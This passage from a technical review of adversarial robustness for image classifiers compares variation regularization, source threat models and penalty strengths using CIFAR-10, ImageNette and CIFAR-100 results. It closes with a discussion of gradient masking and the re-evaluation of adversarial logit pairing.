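In 2022 Dai and colleagues combined AlexNet-based PAT with VR, computing the penalty with Fast-LPV, and called the result PAT-VR. The next table gives their results on the same four attacks, together with accuracy under PPGD and LPA at LPIPS radius 0.5. The unpenalized results at radii 0.7 and 1 come from Laidlaw and colleagues.

| LPIPS radius | λ | Clean | Union | StAdv | Recolor | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | LPA | PPGD |
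|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 3.7% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 80.0% | 16.7% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 9.8% | 26.6% |
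| 1 | 0.05 | 72.1% | 28.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 18.5% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 30.8% | 56.9% |

The unpenalized network at radius 0.5 failed mainly on StAdv. Doubling the radius raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Keeping the radius at 0.5 and setting λ = 0.1 raised union accuracy to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The penalized network also had higher clean and union accuracy than the unpenalized one at radius 0.7. On these attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy with much less loss of clean accuracy than a larger radius did. Both changes lowered ℓ∞ accuracy, from 38.8% to 31.4% with the penalty and to 28.7% with the larger radius.

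At radius 1, the penalty had little room to raise union accuracy, which cannot exceed ℓ∞ accuracy. Without the penalty, union accuracy was 27.8% and ℓ∞ accuracy was 28.7%, so a gain of more than 0.9 points required higher ℓ∞ accuracy, which the penalty raised by only 0.7 points. Union accuracy rose to 28.8%, a change too small to count as an improvement without repeated runs.

So the penalty and the larger source seem to be substitutes, at least against these four attacks. They may also work in partly the same way, because Fast-LPV can return points beyond the stated radius, and penalizing variation at those points would in effect enlarge the source. Measuring the LPIPS distance of the points Fast-LPV returns would test this.

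Under LPA, the penalty mostly improved robustness inside the source, where the training attack had been too weak. An LPA attack of radius 0.5 stays inside the source of every network in the table, so it is a foreseen attack. Yet the network trained with PAT at radius 0.5 kept only 2.2% accuracy under it, which suggests that Fast-LPA, the training attack, misses many of the damaging images in its own ball. With λ = 0.1, accuracy under LPA rose to 29.7% for training radius 0.5, and from 9.8% to 30.8% for training radius 1. The PPGD figures are less informative because PPGD is the weaker attack. For training radius 1 and λ = 0.05, accuracy was 56.7% under PPGD but 18.5% under LPA, so PPGD missed at least 46% of the images on which LPA succeeded within the same ball.

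Training with the penalty on a small ℓ2 source did not match PAT-VR's 29.7% accuracy. Dai and colleagues' ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 with λ = 1 had 4.12% accuracy under LPA and the source attack together, compared with 0.49% without the penalty. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the source matters even with a penalty.

### StAdv and Recolor as sources

Dai and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with StAdv at a bound of 0.03 and with Recolor at 0.04. Every target in the table includes the source attack, so a network has to withstand the source attack as well as the new one. The paper's text describes the StAdv network's 3.57% and 5.83% as ℓ2 results, but its table lists them under ℓ∞.

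| Source | λ | Clean | Union | Source | StAdv, 0.05 | Recolor, 0.06 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 0 | 86.94% | 0.96% | 54.04% | 12.62% | 3.27% | 3.57% | 5.63% |
| StAdv | 1 | 81.24% | 4.44% | 62.78% | 31.09% | 13.10% | 5.83% | 9.97% |
| Recolor | 0 | 94.88% | 0.00% | 39.11% | 0.00% | 21.75% | 5.38% | 3.07% |
| Recolor | 1 | 94.13% | 0.17% | 72.92% | 0.20% | 66.02% | 26.81% | 20.03% |

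The penalty transfers well to a larger bound of the same attack. Of the images that the StAdv network classified correctly at the source bound, it still classified 23% correctly at the larger bound without the penalty and 50% with it. For Recolor, the share rose from 56% to 91%.

Transfer to other attack types is weak. Even with the penalty, the StAdv network's accuracy stays below 14% on all other types, although the ℓ∞ radius is only half the usual one. This is consistent with the poor linear fit from StAdv to other attacks. The Recolor network has almost no accuracy under StAdv. Its gains against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks look better, but its baseline is unreliable.

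That baseline is the network described earlier whose accuracy fell from 86.62% under ten-step Recolor attacks to 39.11% under 100 steps. It had learned to resist the images that the ten-step training attack could find, but the source threat model still contained others that fooled it. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from correcting overfitting to a weak attack. The baseline also could not have scored above 39.11% on any of the targets, since each one includes the source attack.

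Ordinary training on Recolor doesn't always fail this way. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Recolor, also with ten attack steps and no penalty, and it kept 65.0% accuracy under 200 steps at a bound of 0.06, about the same as the penalized ResNet-18's 66.02%. The ResNet-50 was a larger network and trained at the larger bound, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A fair baseline would train with enough attack steps that adding more hardly changes the measured accuracy.

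The StAdv network's source accuracy also rose, by 8.74 points. Overfitting may explain some of that gain too, but Dai and colleagues report a ten-step result only for Recolor.

### When a larger source hurts

Enlarging the source threat model along one kind of change does little for robustness to other kinds. Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the bounds used in training for StAdv and Recolor. Accuracy at the original bounds rose from 53.9% to 76.1% for StAdv and from 65.0% to 81.2% for Recolor, but union accuracy over the four attacks was still only 0.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

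Adding a second type of attack to training can reduce robustness to a third. In 2025 Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained network on whichever of ℓ2 and StAdv was worse for each image. They did not train on Recolor or ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy under Recolor rose from 44.94% to 49.03%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 28.41% to 12.51%.

Xie and colleagues include PAT among the methods that broaden the source threat model without addressing such conflicts. They explain the conflict between ℓp and colour attacks using the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image. For small changes, the loss that an ℓ2 attack can add is proportional to the length of g. A colour attack can use only the part of g that lies along colour directions, so resisting it means removing that part. But g must also have some minimum component along a direction u that matters for the task.

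Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the colour direction is (1, 0), and g must have a component of at least 1 along u. The shortest such gradient is u, with length 1. A gradient with no colour part has the form (0, b), and the shortest one satisfies 0.8b = 1, so b = 1.25. A network with this gradient completely resists colour changes but is 25% more sensitive to small ℓ2 attacks than a network with gradient u.

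The argument holds only for small changes, and the size of the effect depends on how much u overlaps with the colour directions. Xie and colleagues' method predicts the type of attack from the image's frequency spectrum and uses filters trained for that type, which avoids a single compromise across types. On CIFAR-100 it had 13.6% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% under the colour attack ACE. Because it learns the types from known attacks, it does not remove the need for a source threat model whose robustness transfers to other attacks.

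### ℓ2 or ℓ∞

Many defenders will start with an ℓp source because ℓp attacks take little compute and are well tested. Ten of the twelve attacks in the 2025 comparison are not ℓp attacks, and averaging over those ten compares the two sources more fairly.

| Source | Penalty | Clean | Average of ten | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | None | 91.08% | 43.2% | 0.10% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | None | 85.53% | 47.4% | 1.31% |
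| ℓ2, 0.5 | VR | 89.99% | 48.2% | 5.40% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | VR | 82.58% | 49.6% | 5.08% |

Without a penalty, the ℓ∞ source leads by 4.2 points on average. VR reduces that lead to 1.4 points, while the ℓ2 network has 7.4 points more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 with VR is therefore the better default. The differences are larger under some individual attacks. With VR, the ℓ∞ source is at least ten points better under Snow and Kaleidoscope, and the ℓ2 source is about ten points better under Wood and twelve under JPEG.

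This ranking does not carry over to larger photographs. On ImageNette, the 2025 networks with ALR had 52.92% union accuracy over four attacks with an ℓ∞ source and 18.01% with an ℓ2 source. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues found the opposite ranking over five attacks, with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. The radii may explain the reversal, and a claim that one norm transfers better than another means little without them. The ImageNette networks trained on ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 or ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues tested at an ℓ2 radius of 4.7 and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. If they also trained at those radii, their ℓ2 source was nearly five times as large as the ImageNette one and their ℓ∞ source was half as large.

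The 2025 paper leaves open how to choose the first attack and calls for a measure of how similar two attacks are. The directed Hausdorff distance from the 2022 paper is one candidate, since it measures how far the target attack's features lie from the source's. But computing it requires a trained network and a known target attack, and a defender who has both can measure accuracy under that attack directly.

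To choose a source threat model, a defender can train one network on each candidate, keeping several known attacks of different types out of training, and then compare the networks' union accuracy on those attacks at similar clean accuracy. Because the held-out attacks influence the choice, the final test needs different ones.

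## Setting the penalty strength against clean and source accuracy

In all eight of the 2022 λ sweeps, the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy and raised union accuracy. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much accuracy on ordinary images to give up for accuracy under attack.

### Accuracy as λ grows

In 2022 Dai and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 three times, from different random seeds. The table gives the means and standard deviations across the three runs for models trained with the penalty on the logits. Union accuracy covers the source attack, StAdv, Recolor, ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 12/255.

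| Source | λ | Clean | Source accuracy | Source + StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 | 88.29 ± 0.51% | 67.15 ± 0.45% | 1.21 ± 0.46% | 0.52 ± 0.25% |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 87.39 ± 0.36% | 68.75 ± 0.08% | 10.31 ± 0.41% | 5.93 ± 0.38% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 86.07 ± 0.50% | 68.78 ± 0.17% | 18.71 ± 2.79% | 8.70 ± 0.50% |
| ℓ2 | 0.75 | 84.54 ± 0.61% | 67.97 ± 0.15% | 23.24 ± 0.94% | 10.69 ± 0.15% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 84.71 ± 1.32% | 67.39 ± 0.29% | 33.70 ± 5.27% | 11.58 ± 0.37% |
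| ℓ∞ | 0 | 83.01 ± 0.29% | 47.44 ± 0.08% | 4.17 ± 0.26% | 2.16 ± 0.28% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 82.70 ± 0.56% | 48.38 ± 0.39% | 4.87 ± 0.66% | 2.61 ± 0.43% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 81.79 ± 0.29% | 48.65 ± 0.25% | 6.33 ± 0.83% | 3.47 ± 0.50% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 78.87 ± 0.72% | 49.16 ± 0.12% | 12.96 ± 0.81% | 8.53 ± 0.70% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 74.24 ± 2.04% | 48.62 ± 0.20% | 19.91 ± 1.12% | 13.35 ± 0.83% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks ended with almost the same gain in union accuracy, about 11 points, but the ℓ2 networks lost 3.58 points of clean accuracy and the ℓ∞ networks lost 8.77.

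Strong penalties also make training results less predictable. With the ℓ∞ source, the standard deviation of clean accuracy rises from 0.29 points without a penalty to 2.04 at λ = 0.5. With the ℓ2 source at λ = 1, accuracy under StAdv has a standard deviation of 5.27 points, so the 34.40% from the single run in the main results could easily have been 28% or 39%. Union accuracy varies less in this setting because the larger ℓ∞ attack, under which accuracy averages 13.62%, limits it in every run.

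At the other end of the range, λ = 0.05 changed the clean and union accuracy of the ℓ∞ networks by less than the spread between runs. The other networks in the 2022 paper had one run each because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Differences of a point or less between neighbouring values of λ may therefore be due to chance.

### A worked choice

Suppose a defender wants to use a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. In the 2022 results for this model, every attack is taken in union with the source attack.

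| λ | Clean | Source accuracy | StAdv | ℓ2, radius 1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 20.89% | 1.10% |
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 50.42% | 5.54% | 20.85% | 3.42% |
| 0.3 | 83.47% | 51.19% | 15.00% | 20.01% | 9.81% |
| 0.5 | 80.43% | 51.16% | 21.05% | 20.76% | 12.06% |
| 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 22.30% | 14.72% |

Increasing λ from 0 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.46 points and raises union accuracy by 8.71 points, or 3.5 points gained for each point lost. From 0.3 to 0.5, clean accuracy falls by 3.04 points and union accuracy rises by 2.25. From 0.5 to 0.7, clean accuracy falls by 7.70 points and union accuracy rises by 2.66, or about a third of a point gained for each point lost.

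The gain slows because the penalty improves accuracy against StAdv but barely changes it against the larger ℓ2 attack. Up to λ = 0.3, StAdv is the more damaging attack, and union accuracy rises with StAdv accuracy. By λ = 0.5, accuracy against each attack is about 21%. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy against the ℓ2 attack, so further improvement against StAdv raises it less.

If clean accuracy must stay above 82%, the defender should choose λ = 0.3. Interpolating between the rows suggests that λ = 0.4 would add about one point of union accuracy but put clean accuracy almost exactly on the limit, leaving no margin for variation between runs. At λ = 0.3 the margin is 1.47 points, twice the standard deviation of the ResNet-18 at the same λ. If the limit were 83%, λ = 0.3 would pass by only 0.47 points, and a second training run might fail. The defender can measure clean accuracy on the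 network that will be deployed, so a failed run wastes only training time.

A defender without a fixed limit can weigh the two accuracies by how often attacks occur. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs and always find the attack in the set that works, expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · union accuracy.

On this measure, λ = 0.3 beats λ = 0 when q exceeds 22%, λ = 0.5 beats 0.3 above 57%, and λ = 0.7 beats 0.5 above 74%. An ordinarily trained network with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness would beat all five networks when q is below about 54%. The formula is therefore useful for ranking penalties only if the defender has another reason to train adversarially, such as a source attack that is certain to occur.

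The price also depends on the rest of the training method. Some alternatives in the 2022 paper give a better exchange than a stronger logit penalty, although each figure comes from one run:

- A penalty of λ = 0.5 on the features before the last layer of the same WideResNet raised union accuracy from 1.10% to 4.14% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.07 points.
- TRADES with VR at λ = 1 gave the WideResNet 75.99% clean and 15.08% union accuracy, better on both counts than ordinary adversarial training with λ = 0.7.
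- On CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ source, TRADES without VR had 53.80% clean and 3.33% union accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training needed λ = 0.2 to reach 3.48%, and its clean accuracy was then 48.97%.

### Why source accuracy rises before it falls

As λ increases, clean accuracy falls almost steadily, but source accuracy usually rises at moderate λ and then drops back. The WideResNet's source accuracy rose from 49.86% to 51.19%, then fell to 49.94%. The rise is small but probably real, since ResNet-18's mean source accuracy over three runs rises by about 1.7 points with either source, several times the spread between runs.

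Source accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. For the WideResNet, that share climbs at every step:

| λ | Clean | Share that survives | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93% | 58.0% | 49.86% |
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 59.4% | 50.42% |
| 0.3 | 83.47% | 61.3% | 51.19% |
| 0.5 | 80.43% | 63.6% | 51.16% |
| 0.7 | 72.73% | 68.7% | 49.94% |

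At first the share rises faster than clean accuracy falls. After λ = 0.5, clean accuracy falls faster.

ImageNette with an ℓ2 source is the exception, with source accuracy falling at every step from 84.99% without a penalty to 83.08% at λ = 1. Without the penalty, 95.6% of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under attack, so that share could not rise much. At λ = 1 clean accuracy is 85.22%, so even if the model had classified all of those images correctly under attack, source accuracy would have been only 0.23 points higher than without the penalty.

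The attack is so weak because the images are large. The 2022 experiments used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for both CIFAR and ImageNette, but resized the ImageNette photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The resized photographs have 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR images, so an attack that spreads its change evenly can alter each value only a seventh as much. The trade-off between clean and union accuracy is also unusual here. The first step, to λ = 0.25, lowers clean accuracy by 2.11 points and raises union accuracy by 0.94, while the last, from 0.75 to 1, lowers clean accuracy by only 0.61 and raises union accuracy by 2.52, so the sweep gives no evidence that λ = 1 is high enough.

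TRADES networks are another exception to the usual pattern, since adding VR lowered their source accuracy in six of the seven settings, by as much as 4.15 points. TRADES already penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, so it may already provide the gain that VR brings to ordinary adversarial training. But Dai and colleagues report only one nonzero λ for each TRADES network, so a weaker penalty might still raise source accuracy.

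### Why clean accuracy falls

Dai and colleagues suggest that VR makes the decision boundary smooth, "which may prevent the model from fitting certain inputs well." This could happen when fitting an unusual training image requires a steep boundary nearby. Suppose that fitting the image lowers its adversarial loss from 2.0 to 0.5 but raises the variation there from 1 to 5. The loss falls by 1.5 and the penalty rises by 4λ, so fitting the image lowers the training objective only when λ is below 0.375. As λ grows, the model fits fewer images of this kind.

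The 2025 paper describes the trade-off with Corollary 3.2, which bounds union loss minus clean loss by the displacement of the logits. If a penalty makes displacement small and union loss stays high, clean loss must also be high, whatever the shape of the boundary.

This explains a higher clean loss but not necessarily more errors. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with VR discussed earlier had a loss of 2.11 under StAdv, and the fitted slope puts its variation over StAdv at about 1.26. Displacement lies between half the variation and all of it, so the clean loss must be at least 2.11 − √2 · 1.26 = 0.32. If displacement is only half the variation, this minimum rises to 1.22. Yet a network could have a loss of 1.22 on every clean image and still classify them all correctly if it gave the right class a probability of 30% and each of the nine others about 8%. Something else must cause the errors, and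 one such cause would be images that training has left poorly fitted.

When λ rose from 0 to 0.5 with the same source, clean accuracy fell by 5.50 points for the WideResNet and 9.92 for the ResNet-18, in single runs. This fits the first explanation, since a larger network may be able to fit awkward images with less variation. The evidence is weak because equal λ doesn't imply equal variation in two different networks.

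Three measurements would separate the explanations better:

1. Clean accuracy on the training images, at each λ. If the penalty prevents fitting, this should fall along with test accuracy.
2. The minimum clean loss that Corollary 3.2 implies, using measured displacements. If the actual clean loss is far above it, the corollary is not what holds the loss up.
3. A second training run that drops the penalty for the training images the first network got wrong. On the smooth-boundary explanation, clean accuracy should recover with little loss of union accuracy. If low displacement and low clean loss are truly in conflict, union accuracy should fall as clean accuracy recovers.

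A recent experiment comes close to the third. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied "boundary samples", images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255). They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack budget on these images alone, either to that tenth or to zero. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitable small attack raised clean accuracy. Reducing the budget on the other images made the network much less robust. So adversarial training can use a weaker attack on some images with almost no loss of robustness to the training attack. Their experiment had no variation penalty, but applying the same idea to one would mean using a smaller λ for boundary samples.

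Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, blaming the loss of clean accuracy on boundaries that adversarial training makes too complicated and that generalize poorly to new images. If that were the main problem, clean accuracy should rise with a little smoothing before falling with more. Instead, ResNet-18's mean clean accuracy is below its starting value at every λ. But VR smooths the network around all images alike, and both problems could exist at once, with too much detail around boundary samples and too little elsewhere.

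Their remedy asks the network's internal representation to change in proportion to the perturbation. For a perturbation Δ, any fraction μ between 0 and 1, and the representation h at any layer,

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) ).

The equation is compatible with VR because it requires the representation to move in a straight line but doesn't constrain how far it moves. A linear extractor satisfies it at any variation, and so does a constant extractor, which has zero variation. Their description sounds incompatible with VR because they say the equation encourages the network to register a perturbation as long as the predicted label stays the same.

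In a few cases, VR reduces clean accuracy only slightly or not at all. With PAT at radius 1, the stronger penalty raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Training against this large source had already lowered clean accuracy a great deal, so the network may have been misclassifying the difficult images before the penalty could affect them. A change this small in one run could also be chance. The Recolor-trained ResNet-18 lost only 0.70 points at λ = 0.5.

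### Choosing λ without the target

The example above used union accuracy to choose λ, but a defender can compute union accuracy only for known attacks. In six of the eight 2022 settings, the main results use the λ with the highest union accuracy in its sweep. A defender who had never seen StAdv could not have chosen λ that way.

Tuning λ on an attack also makes poor use of knowing it, because the defender could train on the attack instead. When Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the worst of all four CIFAR-10 test attacks, it had 77.81% clean and 27.23% union accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained network with λ = 0.5 had 72.91% and 10.58% on the same test. (The WideResNet was an exception, with only 4.98% union accuracy after joint training, perhaps because that training ran for 100 epochs instead of 200.)

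A defender can instead tune λ on some attack types and test it on another. As a small trial, one can take the three-run means for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, leave out one of the four attacks other than the source, choose the λ with the best average accuracy on the other three, and check accuracy on the attack left out. This always selects λ = 0.5, the strongest penalty in the sweep. Accuracy on the left-out attack rises from 4.17% to 19.91% for StAdv, from 27.79% to 33.07% for the larger ℓ∞ attack, and from 47.44% to 48.62% for Recolor. For the larger ℓ2 attack, it goes from 24.67% to 24.59%, so the defender would lose almost nine points of clean accuracy without gaining robustness to that attack.

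The trial also shows that accuracy on held-out attacks is a poor guide to how large λ should be. Average accuracy under attack keeps rising to the end of the sweep, mostly because of StAdv. Without StAdv, the average is less than 0.1 points higher at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.3, while clean accuracy is 4.63 points lower.

Source accuracy gives a better stopping point and requires no knowledge of the target. For each 2022 sweep, the next table compares the λ with the highest source accuracy to the λ with the highest union accuracy. Losses and gains are in percentage points relative to λ = 0.

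| Network and source | λ, best source | Clean lost | Union gained | λ, best union | Clean lost | Union gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.74 | 8.92 | 1 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 3.47 | 5.80 | 0.5 | 9.92 | 10.11 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 2.46 | 8.71 | 0.7 | 13.20 | 13.62 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1.87 | 2.48 | 0.15 | 3.48 | 3.13 |
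| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.72 | 6.80 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 2.55 | 6.14 | 0.2 | 7.06 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 6.69 | 1.89 | 0.75 | 9.39 | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 5.97 | 1.06 | 0.2 | 5.97 | 1.06 |

In seven of the eight sweeps, the λ with the best source accuracy gives more than half of the largest gain in union accuracy. For the WideResNet, it gives 64% of the gain with 19% of the loss in clean accuracy. It gives none of the gain on ImageNette with the ℓ2 source, where the survival share was already so high that the penalty could only lower source accuracy. A defender can spot such a case in advance by computing the survival share of a model trained without the penalty.

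The rule fits these sweeps after the fact, so it needs testing on others. It also doesn't guarantee a good tradeoff. On CIFAR-100, it lowers clean accuracy by about six points and raises union accuracy by one or two, which a limit on the loss of clean accuracy would often rule out.

A defender can set the limit on clean accuracy first, train at three or four values of λ, and keep the one with the best source accuracy among those that meet the limit. Both accuracies should come from validation images, separate from the final test set. The defender can then use held-out attack types to check whether the chosen λ helps at all. The 2022 paper reports some evidence of this kind for Wasserstein, JPEG and elastic attacks. With the ℓ2 source, λ = 1 raised accuracy from 31.75% to 47.58% under the stronger Wasserstein attack, from 6.42% to 21.75% under ℓ1 JPEG, and from 13.49% to 25.67% under elastic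 distortion. With the ℓ∞ source and λ = 0.5, the gains were between four and five points. Dai and colleagues ran these tests only at λ = 0 and the strongest penalty, so a weaker one might have done as well.

The same selection problem arises in methods without a penalty. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. It keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically resets every copy to that average. The paper reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy and between the two norms, as well as good transfer to unseen perturbations. But someone still has to choose each copy's share of the average. With one clean and one adversarial copy, that share works much like λ, and tuning it on the test attacks would likewise mean that those attacks were no longer unseen.

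How much accuracy to give up also depends on how quickly the defender can respond to a new attack. In 2025 Dai and colleagues described the defender's goal as keeping the loss over all known attacks below a strict limit, except during a fixed grace period after a new attack appears. A looser limit applies during that period, while the defender fine-tunes the network. If fine-tuning takes a day, the penalty only has to keep the loss below the looser limit for that day, so a small λ may be enough. A defender who cannot update the network after release has more reason to give up clean accuracy.

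## Checking that a measured gain is real

A defender who gives up clean accuracy for robustness needs to know that the robustness is real. Measured accuracy under attack can rise because the network resists more altered images, or because the attack used in the test is worse at finding the damaging ones. Dai and colleagues published several checks alongside the main 2022 results, so those results are a good case to practise on.

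The table gives accuracy without the penalty and with it. As before, each target attack is joined with the source attack.

| Network and source | λ | Clean | Source | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, radius 1 | StAdv | Recolor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 1 | 88.49 → 85.21% | 66.65 → 67.38% | 6.44 → 13.43% | 34.72 → 40.74% | 0.76 → 34.40% | 66.52 → 67.30% | 0.33 → 11.77% |
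| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.83 → 72.91% | 47.47 → 48.84% | 28.09 → 33.69% | 24.94 → 24.38% | 4.38 → 18.62% | 47.47 → 48.84% | 2.48 → 12.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 85.93 → 72.73% | 49.86 → 49.94% | 28.73 → 35.11% | 20.89 → 22.30% | 2.28 → 25.33% | 49.86 → 49.94% | 1.10 → 14.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 79.67 → 77.80% | 44.36 → 45.42% | 26.14 → 28.41% | 30.82 → 32.08% | 7.31 → 10.57% | 44.36 → 45.42% | 4.35 → 6.83% |
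| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 1 | 88.94 → 85.22% | 84.99 → 83.08% | 0.00 → 9.53% | 79.08 → 80.43% | 1.27 → 18.04% | 72.15 → 75.26% | 0.00 → 6.80% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 80.56 → 78.01% | 49.63 → 50.80% | 32.38 → 35.57% | 49.63 → 50.80% | 34.27 → 42.37% | 49.63 → 50.80% | 25.68 → 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 60.92 → 51.53% | 36.01 → 38.26% | 3.98 → 11.47% | 16.90 → 25.65% | 1.80 → 5.12% | 34.87 → 36.96% | 0.40 → 3.11% |
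| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 54.94 → 48.97% | 22.74 → 25.04% | 12.61 → 16.48% | 14.40 → 15.82% | 3.99 → 4.96% | 22.71 → 24.95% | 2.42 → 3.48% |

Dividing the target accuracy by the source accuracy gives the share of images surviving the source attack that also survive the new one. This separates transfer to the new attack from a gain on the old one. For the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, variation regularization raises the share for StAdv from 1% to 51%. For the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, the share for ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 falls from 53% to 50%, so the penalty did not improve transfer in that case.

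In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNette rows with an ℓ∞ source, the Recolor column is identical to the source column, both before and after regularization, because Recolor added no errors. The rise from 47.47% to 48.84% is therefore the source gain counted again. The same is true of the ℓ2 column for the ImageNette network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. These entries are not evidence for or against transfer.

### Loss gap against accuracy

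The theory concerns the gap between target loss and source loss, and the penalty does shrink this gap. For the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, the cross-entropy gap between StAdv and the source attack fell from 11.62 to 1.25. The gaps to ℓp targets also shrank as λ grew, over a range of radii.

A smaller loss gap does not always come with a smaller accuracy gap. With the ℓ∞ source, the loss gap to ℓ2 targets shrank, but the difference between source accuracy and accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 grew from 22.5 points to 24.5. Smaller logits, discussed earlier, can reduce a loss gap without changing any predictions. The loss gap can also be small because the source loss has risen. The same network's loss under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5 rose from 0.93 to 1.27 with the penalty, while the gap stayed at about zero.

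The accuracy curves therefore matter more than the gap curves. With the ℓ2 source, the penalized network was more accurate than the unpenalized one across the ℓp targets. With the ℓ∞ source, it was more accurate at large radii, most clearly for ℓ∞ targets.

### Gradient masking and the failure of logit pairing

Accuracy figures can also be misleading if the network's errors have become harder for an attack to find but the network is no more robust. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen even in one dimension. Suppose an attacker can move an image to any position t between −1 and 1, with the clean image at t = 0. The network's margin is 2 at the clean image, rises to 3 at t = ±0.3, and then falls steadily to −1 at t = ±1, where the network is wrong. An attack that starts within 0.3 of the clean image and takes small steps follows the gradient back to t = 0, however many steps it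 takes. An attack that starts further out reaches the edge and finds the error.

Here one random start fails 30% of the time, but five independent starts all fail only 0.24% of the time. An image has thousands of directions instead of one, so a few random starts are much less reliable.

Adversarial logit pairing, which also penalizes ℓ2 distances between logits, is the best-known cautionary example for penalties of this kind. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow claimed the best accuracy yet under attack on ImageNet. They reported 27.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network choose one particular wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so it makes a defence look stronger.

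Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the evaluation code that came with the defence. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With their own PGD, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. When the attack aimed for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also has roughly 0% accuracy at this radius, so the defence added almost no robustness and mainly increased the computation an attack needs.

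Engstrom and colleagues then plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Around some images, logit pairing had lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier, and attacks needed more steps to climb it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives the same warning in its title. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% figure came from unreleased models, so the 0.6% figure applies to the released models and not necessarily to the original ones.

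Engstrom and colleagues criticized logit pairing because, as they describe it, it computes the classification loss on clean images and trains with an attack that aims at particular wrong classes. VR keeps the full adversarial loss and uses an attack that accepts any error. These differences make masking less likely, but ruling it out requires attacking the trained networks.

### How far AutoAttack answers the worry

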